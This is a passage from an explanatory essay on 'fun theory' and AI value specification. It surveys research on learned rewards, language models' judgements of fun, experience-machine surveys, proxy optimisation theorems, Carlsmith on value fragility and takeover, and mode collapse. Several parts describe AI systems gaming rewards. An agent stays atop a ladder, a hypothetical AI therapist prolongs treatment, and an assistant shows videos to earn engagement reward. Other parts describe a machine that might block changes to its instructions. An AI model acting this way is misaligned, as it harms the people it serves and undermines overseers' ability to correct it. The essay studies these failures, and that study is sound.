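where r is the true reward of a state and V is its value. The rehearsal has a reward of −1 but a value of about 97, because a concert comes next. With these numbers, the machine starts to prefer endless rehearsals once β is a little over 0.02, which means that it has mixed about 2 per cent of value into the reward.

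The confusion can easily be much greater, because people comparing two short sequences tend to consider where each one leads, while the usual formula assumes that they count only what happens within the sequence. If the violinist compares single days, she will rate a rehearsal highly because it leads to a concert, and the machine will record this as the reward of rehearsing. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the machine's scores match the values exactly, apart from a constant added to all of them. The machine would then score the rehearsal about 97 and the concert about 99. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the mistake is in how the machine interprets the data.

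They found something similar in an earlier experiment, in which Borja Ibarz and others trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* on a learned reward. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the learned reward was high for climbing, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist that learns from transcripts to reward patients for resisting a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would leave and bring no further reward, so the therapist might keep her repeating the one-minute exercise for years. A company whose customers stop paying once they have made friends has a similar incentive, even without a mathematical error.

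The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues accept that real learners are unlikely to mix reward and value so neatly. They expect trouble where the best things are rare and the steps towards them are unpleasant but easy to repeat. Many good activities carry less of this risk because people enjoy the steps. If a machine books too many rehearsals, a violinist who loves rehearsing loses much less than one who dislikes it.

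That possibility also makes the problem harder for fun theory, because the opposite mistake, treating every rehearsal as a mere means, is just as bad. A machine that made this mistake would look for ways to skip rehearsals and would eventually arrive at Yudkowsky's "YOU WIN" screen. To serve the violinist, it has to learn how much of each rehearsal she wants for its own sake. It can't learn this from her choices alone, so it would probably have to ask her.

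### Learning from judgements

Researchers can ask people to rate how fun activities are, and a model trained on such ratings or on human writing can then predict ratings for activities nobody has tried. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, tested these predictions on 121 two-player board games, all variants of noughts and crosses and most of them new. A variant might have a bigger board or count only diagonal lines. About 20 people judged how fun each game would be and about 20 judged how fair it was, with over 450 people taking part in all. The researchers then asked language models the same questions 20 times per game, leaving the definition of fun open for both people and models.

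Models that wrote out some reasoning before answering came closer to people's ratings of fun than models that answered at once, but more advanced models were not consistently closer than simpler ones. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because a model judging fun has to decide what makes a game fun, estimate each of those qualities and then combine them. All six models whose reasoning they could read considered challenge and strategy in more than 95 per cent of their answers. The models varied more in how often they mentioned balance between the players (48 to 86 per cent) and the length of the game (53 to 91 per cent). Models generally wrote much less when judging fun than when judging fairness, which is odd because fun is the vaguer question.

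People also disagreed with each other. For some games, their ratings formed two clusters, one high and one low, and most models failed to capture this. An average hides such a split, because a game that everyone rates 50 out of 100 has the same average as one that half the players rate 90 and the other half rate 10. A designer who knew about the split could offer the second game to the half who would love it.

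Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, found the same weakness with mathematics problems. They recruited 63 people online, had each think about ten problems for at least a minute apiece, and asked how interesting and difficult each problem was. Twelve language models rated the same problems. The models predicted people's average interest fairly well, accounting for 48% to 78% of the variation (R² of 0.48 to 0.78). Ratings from one random half of the participants accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models did about as well as other people would.

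The models were much worse at reproducing the range of opinion. The researchers measured how far, on average, one group's ratings would have to move to match another's. The distance was 9.5 points out of 100 between two halves of the human participants, and from 12.4 to 21.9 between people and models. Mistral 7B, a small model, matched people most closely, while GPT-5's distance was 21.2. Combining answers from several models reduced the distance to roughly the human level, but the researchers had to compare the models with people to choose which ones to combine.

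They also found that difficulty explained 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's interest, but around 90 per cent or more for models that reason before answering. These models seem to treat hard problems as interesting almost by definition. A system that chose people's activities on this basis would overestimate the appeal of difficulty, much as Hurka's measure did when it ranked filling in seven forms above singing at a wedding.

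Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how well current ones would do. Another limitation, which a newer model could hardly remove, is that the people who rated the board games had never played them. Their ratings record what they expected to enjoy, and such expectations can be wrong. The train passengers in London, for example, enjoyed talking more than they had expected. Inventors are probably even worse judges. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), people made up board games and generally thought that their own would be fun, but their ratings had almost no relation to the predictions of a program that simulates novice players. The program may be wrong too, but the researchers had asked for fun games, so the inventors were probably reluctant to admit that theirs weren't.

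### Turning games into programs

A rating gives a machine a number but not a description of what the person is trying to do. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, tried to capture the description as well. They were interested in the odd goals people set themselves, such as one man's project of parking in every space in a supermarket car park. They showed participants a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture and asked each to invent a single-player game, which produced 98 usable games. One participant proposed a game that awards a point each time the player throws a ball against a wall and catches it.

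The researchers translated every game by hand into a small programming language. Each program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it, and sometimes how to set up the room and when the game ends. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing and calculate the score. The programs are easy to inspect. Davidson and colleagues note that many systems that infer rewards from behaviour use neural networks whose results nobody can interpret, and that these systems can fail in new situations.

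They then trained a second program to tell the invented games from damaged copies, in which they had replaced part of the code at random. This program gave each game a score based on 89 features, such as whether the parts of the game were related. They used the score to search for new games. Some of the new games were of the same general type as a human game, and 100 people rated these about as fun as the human ones. Games of other types scored about a point lower for fun on a five-point scale. In one of them, players had to throw golf balls into a bin but lost four points for every ball that went in.

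Raters judged games with higher scores from the trained program to be more fun and more human-like, but also less creative and less difficult. This makes sense because the program had learned what a typical game looks like. It had also learned one standard for everybody, which the researchers list as a weakness. The raters often disagreed, so a single standard would suit some of them badly.

The method also has limits that better training wouldn't remove. Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal like "I want to do well in school". Even a perfect program for the game with the wall would specify only what counts as a successful throw, so a robot could score thousands of points while the child who invented the game had nothing to do. The program corresponds to the goal and rules in Suits's definition of a game, and leaves out why anyone would want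 to play.

### Using a model's taste to guide exploration

Engineers began using machine judgements of interest in 2023. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) wanted agents that would keep learning new skills indefinitely. An agent that follows learning progress can still waste time on learnable tasks that nobody cares about, such as arranging cutlery in slightly different ways. The researchers thought that every formula for interest so far had failed in practice, so they told GPT-3 which tasks the agent could already do and asked which others a person would find interesting to learn next. The agent then practised the tasks that were both learnable and interesting.

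They tested this in *Crafter*, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring ones such as collecting a particular number of logs, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent.

| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3 could recognize that collecting six logs is much like collecting five. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, so the experiment mainly tests whether GPT-3's judgments matched theirs in fairly obvious cases. In a later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model generates the tasks, and the system compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones before accepting it.

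The latest systems apply the idea to games for people. In *PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026), one AI agent plays a simple game ten times for up to a minute, reporting after each attempt what it learned and what confused it. Another agent then rewrites the game, aiming for beginners to get 10 to 30 per cent of an expert's score and intermediate players 50 to 70 per cent. After three rounds on each of ten games, including versions of *Snake* and *Pac-Man*, new agents improved more with practice than they had on the originals. The average gain rose by 2.7 percentage points for agents on the lowest intelligence setting and 21.9 for those on the highest.

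Cheng uses the agents' improvement as a measurable stand-in for human mastery, and treats mastery as a route to engagement. Both steps are uncertain. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) compared people and language agents over repeated play, and found that people improved clearly while the agents' gains were noisier and didn't last as well. There is also still little evidence that learning is what makes an activity enjoyable. A game could therefore become much easier for agents to improve at without becoming any more fun, and Cheng would need human players to find out.

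### Asking what people would want if they knew more

The methods so far all start from people as they are, including their mistakes. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. The AI would work this out from facts about human minds, so nobody would have to write a rule about humour, which people would presumably want to keep after thinking about it carefully.

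Yudkowsky's proposal fits fun theory better than the other methods do, because fun theory already relies on reflection. But he doesn't define how much more people should know, or in what order they should learn it. Suppose a woman could come to love either chess or gardening, but ten years of either would leave her uninterested in the other. Either way, she would be well informed and glad of the life she has. Telling her more about both in advance might not settle which she should choose, since she would also need to know how it feels to have become someone who loves each of them.

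Novelty causes a special problem because a version of the woman who knew everything would already have the answer to every puzzle and would find them all boring. If the AI asked what this version would enjoy, it might take away the puzzles the real woman still loves. It has to ask what the wiser version would want for the real woman. If the wiser version were kind, she might well want the real woman to find things out for herself. This seems the right question, but the answer depends on how much the wiser version cares about the real woman's pleasures, and knowing more doesn't settle that.

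The requirement that wishes agree also leaves a lot undecided. People have very different tastes, which may remain different even if they knew more, as the readers who argued about Benjamin Franklin suspected. They might still agree on something more general, such as letting everyone choose their own hobbies. The AI would then act on that wish and leave the details to individuals. This is close to Yudkowsky's later suggestion that a helper should improve the rules and otherwise keep out of the way.

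The answer would also be hard to check. If a machine reported that, on full reflection, everybody would want to carve table legs, people could reject the result as absurd. But if they accepted only results they already agreed with, there would be little point in using the machine.

### Whether a machine that knows will also care

Earlier writers had worried about how hard it would be to give a machine a full account of human values. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that language models had shown specifying values to be easier than those writers had suggested. Anyone could ask a model such as GPT-4 whether a plan was acceptable and usually get a sensible answer, although nobody had written out a list of values for it.

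His critics replied that they had always expected an advanced machine to understand people. They worried about whether it would act on what it understood. For example, if the paperclip machine that bargains with people became better at predicting what they enjoy, it would also become better at bribing them.

The reply is right about the difference, but part of Barnett's argument still holds. If a model can reliably judge whether people would enjoy something, an engineer can use its answers as the target for another system. The answers then serve as a specification, even if the model doesn't care about anyone. Whether this works depends on how good the answers are and how strongly the other system is optimised to get favourable ones. The studies of board games and mathematics problems suggest that by 2025 models had captured people's average judgements of fun but not their disagreements. Barnett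 was also mainly concerned with ordinary moral judgements, and a model could be much better at recognising that a plan is cruel than that it is dull.

Describing fun, predicting it and pursuing it are separate abilities. An assistant that plans a man's Saturdays might write a good essay on why people like hill walking, and correctly predict that he would give a walk with his brother 8 out of 10 and an afternoon of short videos 5. It might still show him the videos, because its makers reward it for every minute he looks at the screen. A grandmother who couldn't define fun, and was sometimes surprised by which games the children liked, might still keep changing the games until everybody was laughing.

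A machine can also pursue something that looks like fun without being told to. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents bodies on a simulated island with twelve blocks, a rock and a ring, and left each there for thirty hours without a task. One built a monument that it called a cathedral, surrounded it with eight "sentinels", and tried to hop round them without touching the ground. Another set up ten blocks as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. In the main experiment, the agents began with a file that described them as curious and easily bored, which may explain some of the variety. The researchers judged the behaviour by standard signs of play, including self-imposed rules and make-believe, and left open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

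The agents had no people on the island to consider. An agent that loves inventing games might invent them for others, or it might use up all the blocks. To find out whether a machine pursues people's enjoyment, researchers would have to watch what it does when that enjoyment conflicts with something else it has learned to seek. A fair test for the assistant that plans Saturdays would be whether it suggests the walk when the videos would earn it more reward.

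## What an incomplete specification does under strong optimisation

If an assistant with a poor description of what a man wants fills his Saturday with videos, he can still put down his phone and ring his brother. With the same description, a machine powerful enough to rearrange the whole world might not leave him that option. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that leaving a single component out of its specification could destroy nearly all the value of the future.

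Yudkowsky would welcome a strange future, such as a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But he expects such a future only if minds that want it steer towards it, and he thinks almost any other goal would lead to something as dull as a universe full of paperclips.

He also describes three minds that have almost everything right. One lacks only boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another knows exactly which feelings people enjoy most, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It goes around feeling that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and does none of these things. The third makes real discoveries but puts no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.)

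A paperclip machine's goal omits everything people value, so people unsurprisingly find its universe worthless. The claim about near misses is more interesting, but Yudkowsky supports it mainly with these examples and the reader's reaction to them. He says that only some omissions would be fatal but gives no rule for telling which. Hedonists, who think pleasure is the only thing good for a person, would see nothing wrong with endlessly replaying a blissful experience, or with feeling loved when nobody loves you. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether feelings are enough, and more recently they have surveyed the public.

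### The experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. A user would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. In his 1989 version, people enter for life and forget having done so, according to *The Experience Machine* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. Many philosophers concluded that hedonism must be false, since the machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life.

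In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 84 per cent chose reality over the machine. But about a third of those who refused the machine seemed to reject the terms of the question. Some worried that the machine might break down, for example, and others said they couldn't abandon people who depended on them, although Nozick had specified that everybody else could plug in too.

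Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply attached to the life they already had. In a study published in 2010, he asked students to imagine a stranger coming to their door to apologise that, because of a mix-up, their whole lives so far had been a computer program. The stranger offered to unplug them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

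Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that an attachment to the familiar now favours the machine. Weijers had tried to stop it favouring either side by inventing a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed himself far more in the machine. Weijers asked participants where it would be best for Boris to spend the rest of his life. Rowland put nearly the same question to 81 people but made Boris equally happy in both.

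In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers returned to the original offer with adults he recruited online. In one version, he added that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines. The participants would never have contact with them again, but the machine would supply improved copies of them.

| Choice | Researcher | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay out | Weijers | 84% |
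| Leave the machine for an unknown life | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Leave the machine for a millionaire's life in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers | 45.5% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | Rowland | 90% |
| Enter a machine and leave family and friends behind | Weijers | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered their own | Weijers | 32% |

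Attachment to the familiar explains at most part of the refusals. De Brigard had only 24 students per group, so the gap between the Monaco and unknown-life groups amounts to one student. His prison result could simply mean that people prefer a pleasant illusion to a miserable reality. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher for the question about Boris than for Nozick's, but Weijers attributes only 12 of those points to giving Boris a past in both places, and the rest to asking about a stranger and removing other distractions.

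Rowland's result is hard to explain unless reality matters to some degree. One objection in the encyclopedia is that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 people who chose reality said anything like this when explaining why. A more serious limitation is that Boris gave up nothing for reality, so anyone who thought it might matter slightly had a reason to choose it. Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight.

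The effect of family and friends suggests that much of what people refuse to give up is the company of particular people. Once that company was gone anyway, about two thirds were willing to accept the copies. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still doubts that people value reality itself, and points to the meaning users find in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users mostly meet other real people there, so they give up much less than Boris would.

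These surveys support Yudkowsky's view that people want their feelings to be about something real. They count against his claim that a future without that connection to reality would be worth nothing, because hardly anyone who believed this would have chosen such a life for Boris just to make him happier. But the researchers asked about one life at a time, and people might feel differently about a whole civilisation in tanks.

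### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

An omission matters more if a machine has a reason to use up whatever its designers left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which the machine, a robot, always has such a reason. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person can describe only J of these attributes to the robot, where J < L. This description is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants, and the robot increases it as far as the resources allow. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.

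One example is a company that recommends content to users. It wants advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, diverse content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the company includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy its system optimises. In a simulation, total utility rises at first but soon levels off and falls, as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

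Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. The proxy doesn't penalise these attributes, but lowering any of them frees resources that the robot can use to raise the proxy.

This may do little harm if the floors are high. Their main theorem describes when it becomes disastrous. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. In symbols, the set

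{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

must be compact (roughly, it must have a boundary and not stretch to infinity) for every u. Here s is a state of the world, and C(s) ≤ 0 means that the resources are enough to reach it. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. If the first condition holds, then for any level of utility, however bad, some floor is low enough for the robot to bring the person down to that level or below. This is true whichever attributes the person puts in the proxy and whatever method the robot uses.

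### Nine units of a good life

A constructed example shows how much depends on these conditions. A machine divides 9 units of a person's time among novelty, challenge and company, but the proxy it optimises omits company. It starts with 3 units for each, then moves time from company to the other two equally.

The table gives the true value of the result under two assumptions. If value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of novelty, challenge and company, each extra unit of any of them adds less than the unit before, and plenty of one can partly make up for a lack of another. If value is the product of the three amounts, novelty and challenge are worth nothing to someone who has no company.

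| Novelty and challenge together | Company | Value as a sum of square roots | Value as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 5.20 | 27 |
| 7 | 2 | 5.16 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 5.00 | 16 |
| 8.9 | 0.1 | 4.54 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 4.24 | 0 |

When the machine has finished, the sum has dropped by 18 per cent and the product by 100 per cent. If a unit of novelty were always as good as a unit of company, the total would be 9 in every row and the omission would do no harm.

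Yudkowsky's strongest claim, that losing novelty alone would empty the future of value, therefore depends on something like the product. It requires love, discovery and pleasure to be worth next to nothing without novelty. The answers about Boris seem closer to a sum, since many people would accept less reality for more pleasure. Novelty and company may combine differently, and the surveys don't show whether they do.

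The damage also depends on how strongly the machine optimises the proxy. Raising the time for novelty and challenge from 6 units to 8 lowers the sum by only 4 per cent but the product by 41 per cent. Raising it from 8 to 9 improves the proxy by an eighth and reduces the product to zero. A weak system may therefore be useful with a proxy that would be ruinous in a stronger one.

In the table, value never falls below zero because company can't. But suppose the machine could free more time by turning this person's friends against her, which would make company negative. Suppose also that each amount x contributes 1 − e^(−x) to her total, which meets the first condition of the theorem. An equal split gives a total of 2.85. If company can fall to −1, the machine pushes it to that level and the total drops to 0.27. If company can fall to −5, the total is about −145, even though she has 7 units each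 of novelty and challenge.

### How wrong a specification has to be

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes value fragility to mean that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He finds an AI that maximises paperclips a misleading example, because its goal is much more than slightly different from what people want. He is far less sure what would happen with a machine that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had slightly odd ideas of what those words meant.

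Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's three minds are slightly wrong in specific ways, because each has lost an entire component. Yudkowsky has at times suggested more broadly that even small changes to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness rapidly reduce the value of a future.

We can use the nine units to show the difference between omitting something and undervaluing it. Suppose the machine includes company but gives it half its proper weight. The result is disappointing but not catastrophic, whether value is a sum or a product. If value is the sum of square roots, the machine allocates 4 units to novelty, 4 to challenge and 1 to company, and the person loses 4 per cent of the value she could have had. If value is the product, and the machine raises company to the power of a half, it chooses 3.6, 3.6 and 1.8, and she loses 14 per cent.

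Small errors of weight can do more harm than this. In the violinist's case, which followed a theorem by Marklund and colleagues, one slightly wrong score filled her diary with rehearsals because the machine gave every rehearsal the same score, however many she had already had. In the nine-unit example, each extra unit of novelty adds less to the machine's score than the one before, so the machine keeps some time for company even though it undervalues it. A specification tolerates more mistakes when everything in it has diminishing returns than when some item is always worth repeating.

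Carlsmith also asks whether real machines, or the people in charge of them, would pursue any goal to the limit. He thinks the worry requires some extremity, because agents with similar values tend to behave alike when they pursue those values mildly. In the example, mild pursuit would mean stopping after the first row or two instead of carrying on to the last.

Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for the common hope that a future shaped by several powerful agents would be safer than one shaped by a single agent, even if none of them had quite the right values. The example suggests when this hope might be justified. Suppose one machine controls half of the person's time and omits company, while another controls the other half and omits novelty. Between them they give her 2.25 units of novelty, 4.5 of challenge and 2.25 of company. The sum is 5.12 and the product about 22.8, so she loses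 only 1 per cent by the first measure or 16 per cent by the second. But this works only because the machines make different mistakes and she benefits from both machines. If both omit company, she is no better off than before. If each machine looks after a separate population, everybody lacks something important.

In another essay, Carlsmith argues that missing items are not the only problem. Human bodies are a very inefficient use of atoms if the aim is to produce as much pleasure or fun as possible, so a machine that maximised only the total would have a reason to replace people with something better at having fun. In his view, decent people hold back from this partly out of niceness, which gives some weight to what others want because they want it, and partly out of respect for boundaries such as bodies and property.

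He imagines a law-abiding group of people who like to fill their garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but a liberal society would leave them alone. The nine-unit example lacks this restraint, because the machine controls how the person spends all her time. It would still control her time if the list had more components or a better formula for combining them.

### Restraint and revision

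Nobody will ever write a complete list, so it matters whether an incomplete one can be made safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that it can, at least in their model, if the robot leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged. The person can also do better by revising the proxy as the robot works.

Suppose the person now starts with 1 unit of novelty, 3 of challenge and 5 of company, which is worth 4.97 as a sum of square roots or 15 as a product. A machine that may not change the amount of company can at best split the other 4 units equally between novelty and challenge. This raises the scores to 5.06 and 20, though she could do better if company could change too.

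She can reach the best result by choosing more carefully which attributes the machine may trade. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method, she picks two at each check, the one she would gain most from increasing and the one she would lose least from reducing, and the machine holds everything else fixed. She first picks novelty and company. The machine leaves challenge at 3 and moves 2 units from company to novelty, so she ends up with 3 of each and the best possible score, 5.20 or 27.

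This depends on her noticing what she lacks. If her friends drift away so gradually that she never misses them, she will not think to add company to the list. The machine must also change things slowly enough for her to react, and it must not prevent her from changing its instructions. If it might sacrifice any amount of company for a tiny gain in novelty, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately. Telling a machine to leave everything else alone is also hard, because that includes things nobody has thought of.

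### How much of a good thing people want

The model also assumes that more of any good thing is always better. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested a similar assumption, which they call the maximisation principle, that people want as much as possible of anything good when nothing practical stands in the way. In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, they asked people how much of various good things they would choose for themselves if they could have any amount.

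People in what the researchers call holistic cultures, which emphasise contradiction, change and context, wanted less happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence than people elsewhere. According to a short online summary, Briefly's *How Much Happiness Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, the study covered 27 countries, and most people's ideals for happiness, health and freedom were around 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum. Matthew Hornsey told Medical Xpress (2018) that people have "blended notions of perfection" that include dark as well as light.

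Someone who chooses 75 out of 100 may dislike the ends of scales. This probably doesn't fully explain the cultural difference, because people in the same cultures did not choose lower levels when asked about society. The answers about lifespan are weaker evidence, since people may have been picturing the dull, endless lives that fun theory is meant to improve.

If the answers are sincere, a system that maximised happiness would give most people more than they want, and would overshoot further in some countries than in others. People may still want something maximised, though. A woman might choose 75 per cent because any more would leave no room for missing a friend who had died. A machine with a complete description of her wishes would stop there without a separate limit, because going further would make her life as a whole worse.

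Moderation is most useful when the description is incomplete. Suppose the machine with nine units is told to aim for 3.5 each of novelty and challenge, then stop. Its description still omits company, but 2 units are left over. If she uses them with her friends, her life is worth 5.16 or 24.5, which is close to the best possible. The target therefore protects something the designer forgot, provided that the machine stops. A machine designed to maximise its certainty of having met the targets might use up her last 2 units checking.

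## How optimisation narrows the variety people want

The machine with nine units of time to divide served only one woman. A system that serves millions of people has a further problem, because they don't all want the same life.

Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, asked people in nine countries about three kinds of good life. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* describes a happy life as comfortable, joyful and secure, and a meaningful one as having purpose and coherence. A psychologically rich life is full of interest, variety and novelty, and it changes how a person sees the world. Almost 4,000 people took part, according to *An Infectious Silver Lining*, a later paper on recovering from COVID. Of these, 50 to 70 per cent said their ideal life would be happy, and 25 to 38 per cent said meaningful. Quartz reported that the psychologically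 rich life was most popular in Germany, where 17 per cent would choose it if they could have only one, and least popular in Singapore, at 7 per cent.

Fun theory emphasises novelty, so it seems to describe the first choice of a minority. But making people pick one life exaggerates the difference, because someone who picks happiness may still want plenty of variety.

The three kinds of life also seem to feel different. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the emotions that best distinguished each kind, in studies of 158 and 435 people. Satisfaction and a lack of regret distinguished a happy life. Grief was among the emotions that distinguished a psychologically rich life in both studies, along with delight and passion in one and thrill and compassion in the other. This doesn't show that anybody wanted the grief, but a system that removed every cause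 of it might also remove some of what makes such a life rich.

Carlsmith's point that similar values diverge under extreme optimisation applies to human ideals too, so whose ideal a system follows matters more as the system gains power. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city and then split. Utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity, but Alexander suggests that, at the limit, the utilitarian view would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious view would have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

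### Variety within a life and between lives

A system can preserve variety within each person's life while eliminating variety between people, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example, four people each hear one song an evening for four evenings.

| Arrangement | Different songs each person hears | Different songs in the whole group | Second number divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears the same song every evening | 1 | 1 | 1 |
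| Everyone hears the same four songs | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Each person hears one song of their own, four times | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Each person hears four songs that nobody else hears | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The last column measures how much people's evenings differ from one another. The second and third arrangements have the same group total, so counting the songs across the whole group doesn't distinguish them. In the second, everyone has a varied week, but nobody can recommend a song the others haven't heard. In the third, people have plenty of songs to recommend to each other, but each person is probably tired of hearing one song.

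The fourth arrangement has the highest numbers, but it isn't obviously the best. People found chocolate more intense when someone else was tasting it too, and friends who know none of the same songs can't sing together. Most people probably want some overlap, so maximising difference is no better a target than maximising happiness.

### Serving the average

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A, the other 40 prefer answer B, and each person approves only of the answer they prefer. A system that gives everyone the single answer with the highest average approval will always give A, so the 40 people who prefer B will never get an answer they approve of.

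Giving A to a random 60 per cent of people and B to the rest restores the variety, but only 52 people in a hundred would then get the answer they prefer (60 per cent of the 60 who prefer A, plus 40 per cent of the 40 who prefer B), compared with 60 if everyone got A. Asking each person first would satisfy all of them. Varying the answers between people is useful here only if each person gets the one they prefer.

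A language model does not have to give a single answer, because it chooses among answers at random according to their probabilities. Companies commonly train these probabilities on approval while holding the model near its starting point, so that it keeps writing coherent sentences. The training maximises average reward minus β times a penalty, known as the KL divergence, for moving away from the starting probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse what a perfectly trained model would do. Its probability of giving answer y would be

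P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

P₀(y) is the starting probability, R(y) is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β lets the model move far from its starting probabilities.

If the reward is the share of people who approve, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.4. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A, first if both answers began equally likely and then if A began as the rarer one.

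| β | A's share, starting from 50% | Average approval, starting from 50% | A's share, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.58 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.60 | 93% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.60 | over 99.9% |

Much of the variety is lost when optimisation is already strong, for very little gain in approval. With equal starting odds, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises average approval by 2 percentage points and cuts B's share from 12 per cent to 2 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case, with β at 0.001, which they call a commonly used setting. If two answers start equally likely, a reward gap of only 0.1 then makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

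Equal rewards don't solve the problem either. If two jokes earn the same approval, the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a model that began by telling one of them 99 times as often will go on doing so, whatever the value of β. The narrowing, which engineers call mode collapse, can therefore be the correct solution to the problem the designers set rather than a sign of bad training.

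*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a penalty of this kind prevents mode collapse, which sounds like the opposite result. The proof shows only that if an answer's probability starts above zero, it never falls to exactly zero. The answer could still appear once in 10^43 attempts, which is too rare to be of use to anyone who prefers it.

### A taste for the familiar

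The calculation so far assumes that the rewards record what people want. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters also favour familiar text, because people like what they have met before and find easy to read. They write the reward as

R(y) = true quality + α × log P₀(y) + noise

P₀ is again the probability under a model that has only learned to predict text, so it measures how typical an answer is. If α is above zero, raters score an answer higher for being typical.

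The estimate of α used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores, so correctness could not explain any difference in their helpfulness scores. The estimate was 0.57 using one model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

But correctness is only one part of quality. A typical answer may be clearer, and raters are right to reward clarity. The estimate therefore probably reflects both real merit and a liking for the familiar. The people who rated invented games also found the more typical ones more fun.

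Putting this reward into the training formula raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. As a made-up example, suppose two stories are equally good but a model starts out telling the more conventional one 60 per cent of the time. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the conventional story's share rises to 69 per cent. If α is five times β, the power is 6 and the share is 92 per cent. A slight preference for the conventional story, applied to every comparison, is enough to cause this, even if no rater dislikes the unusual one.

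### How alike the answers are

If these mechanisms are strong in practice, a trained model should keep giving similar answers to questions that have many good ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They then used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the embeddings to score how similar two answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

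In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models produced the same nine words. (Both came from the Qwen family, so this is less of a coincidence than it sounds.)

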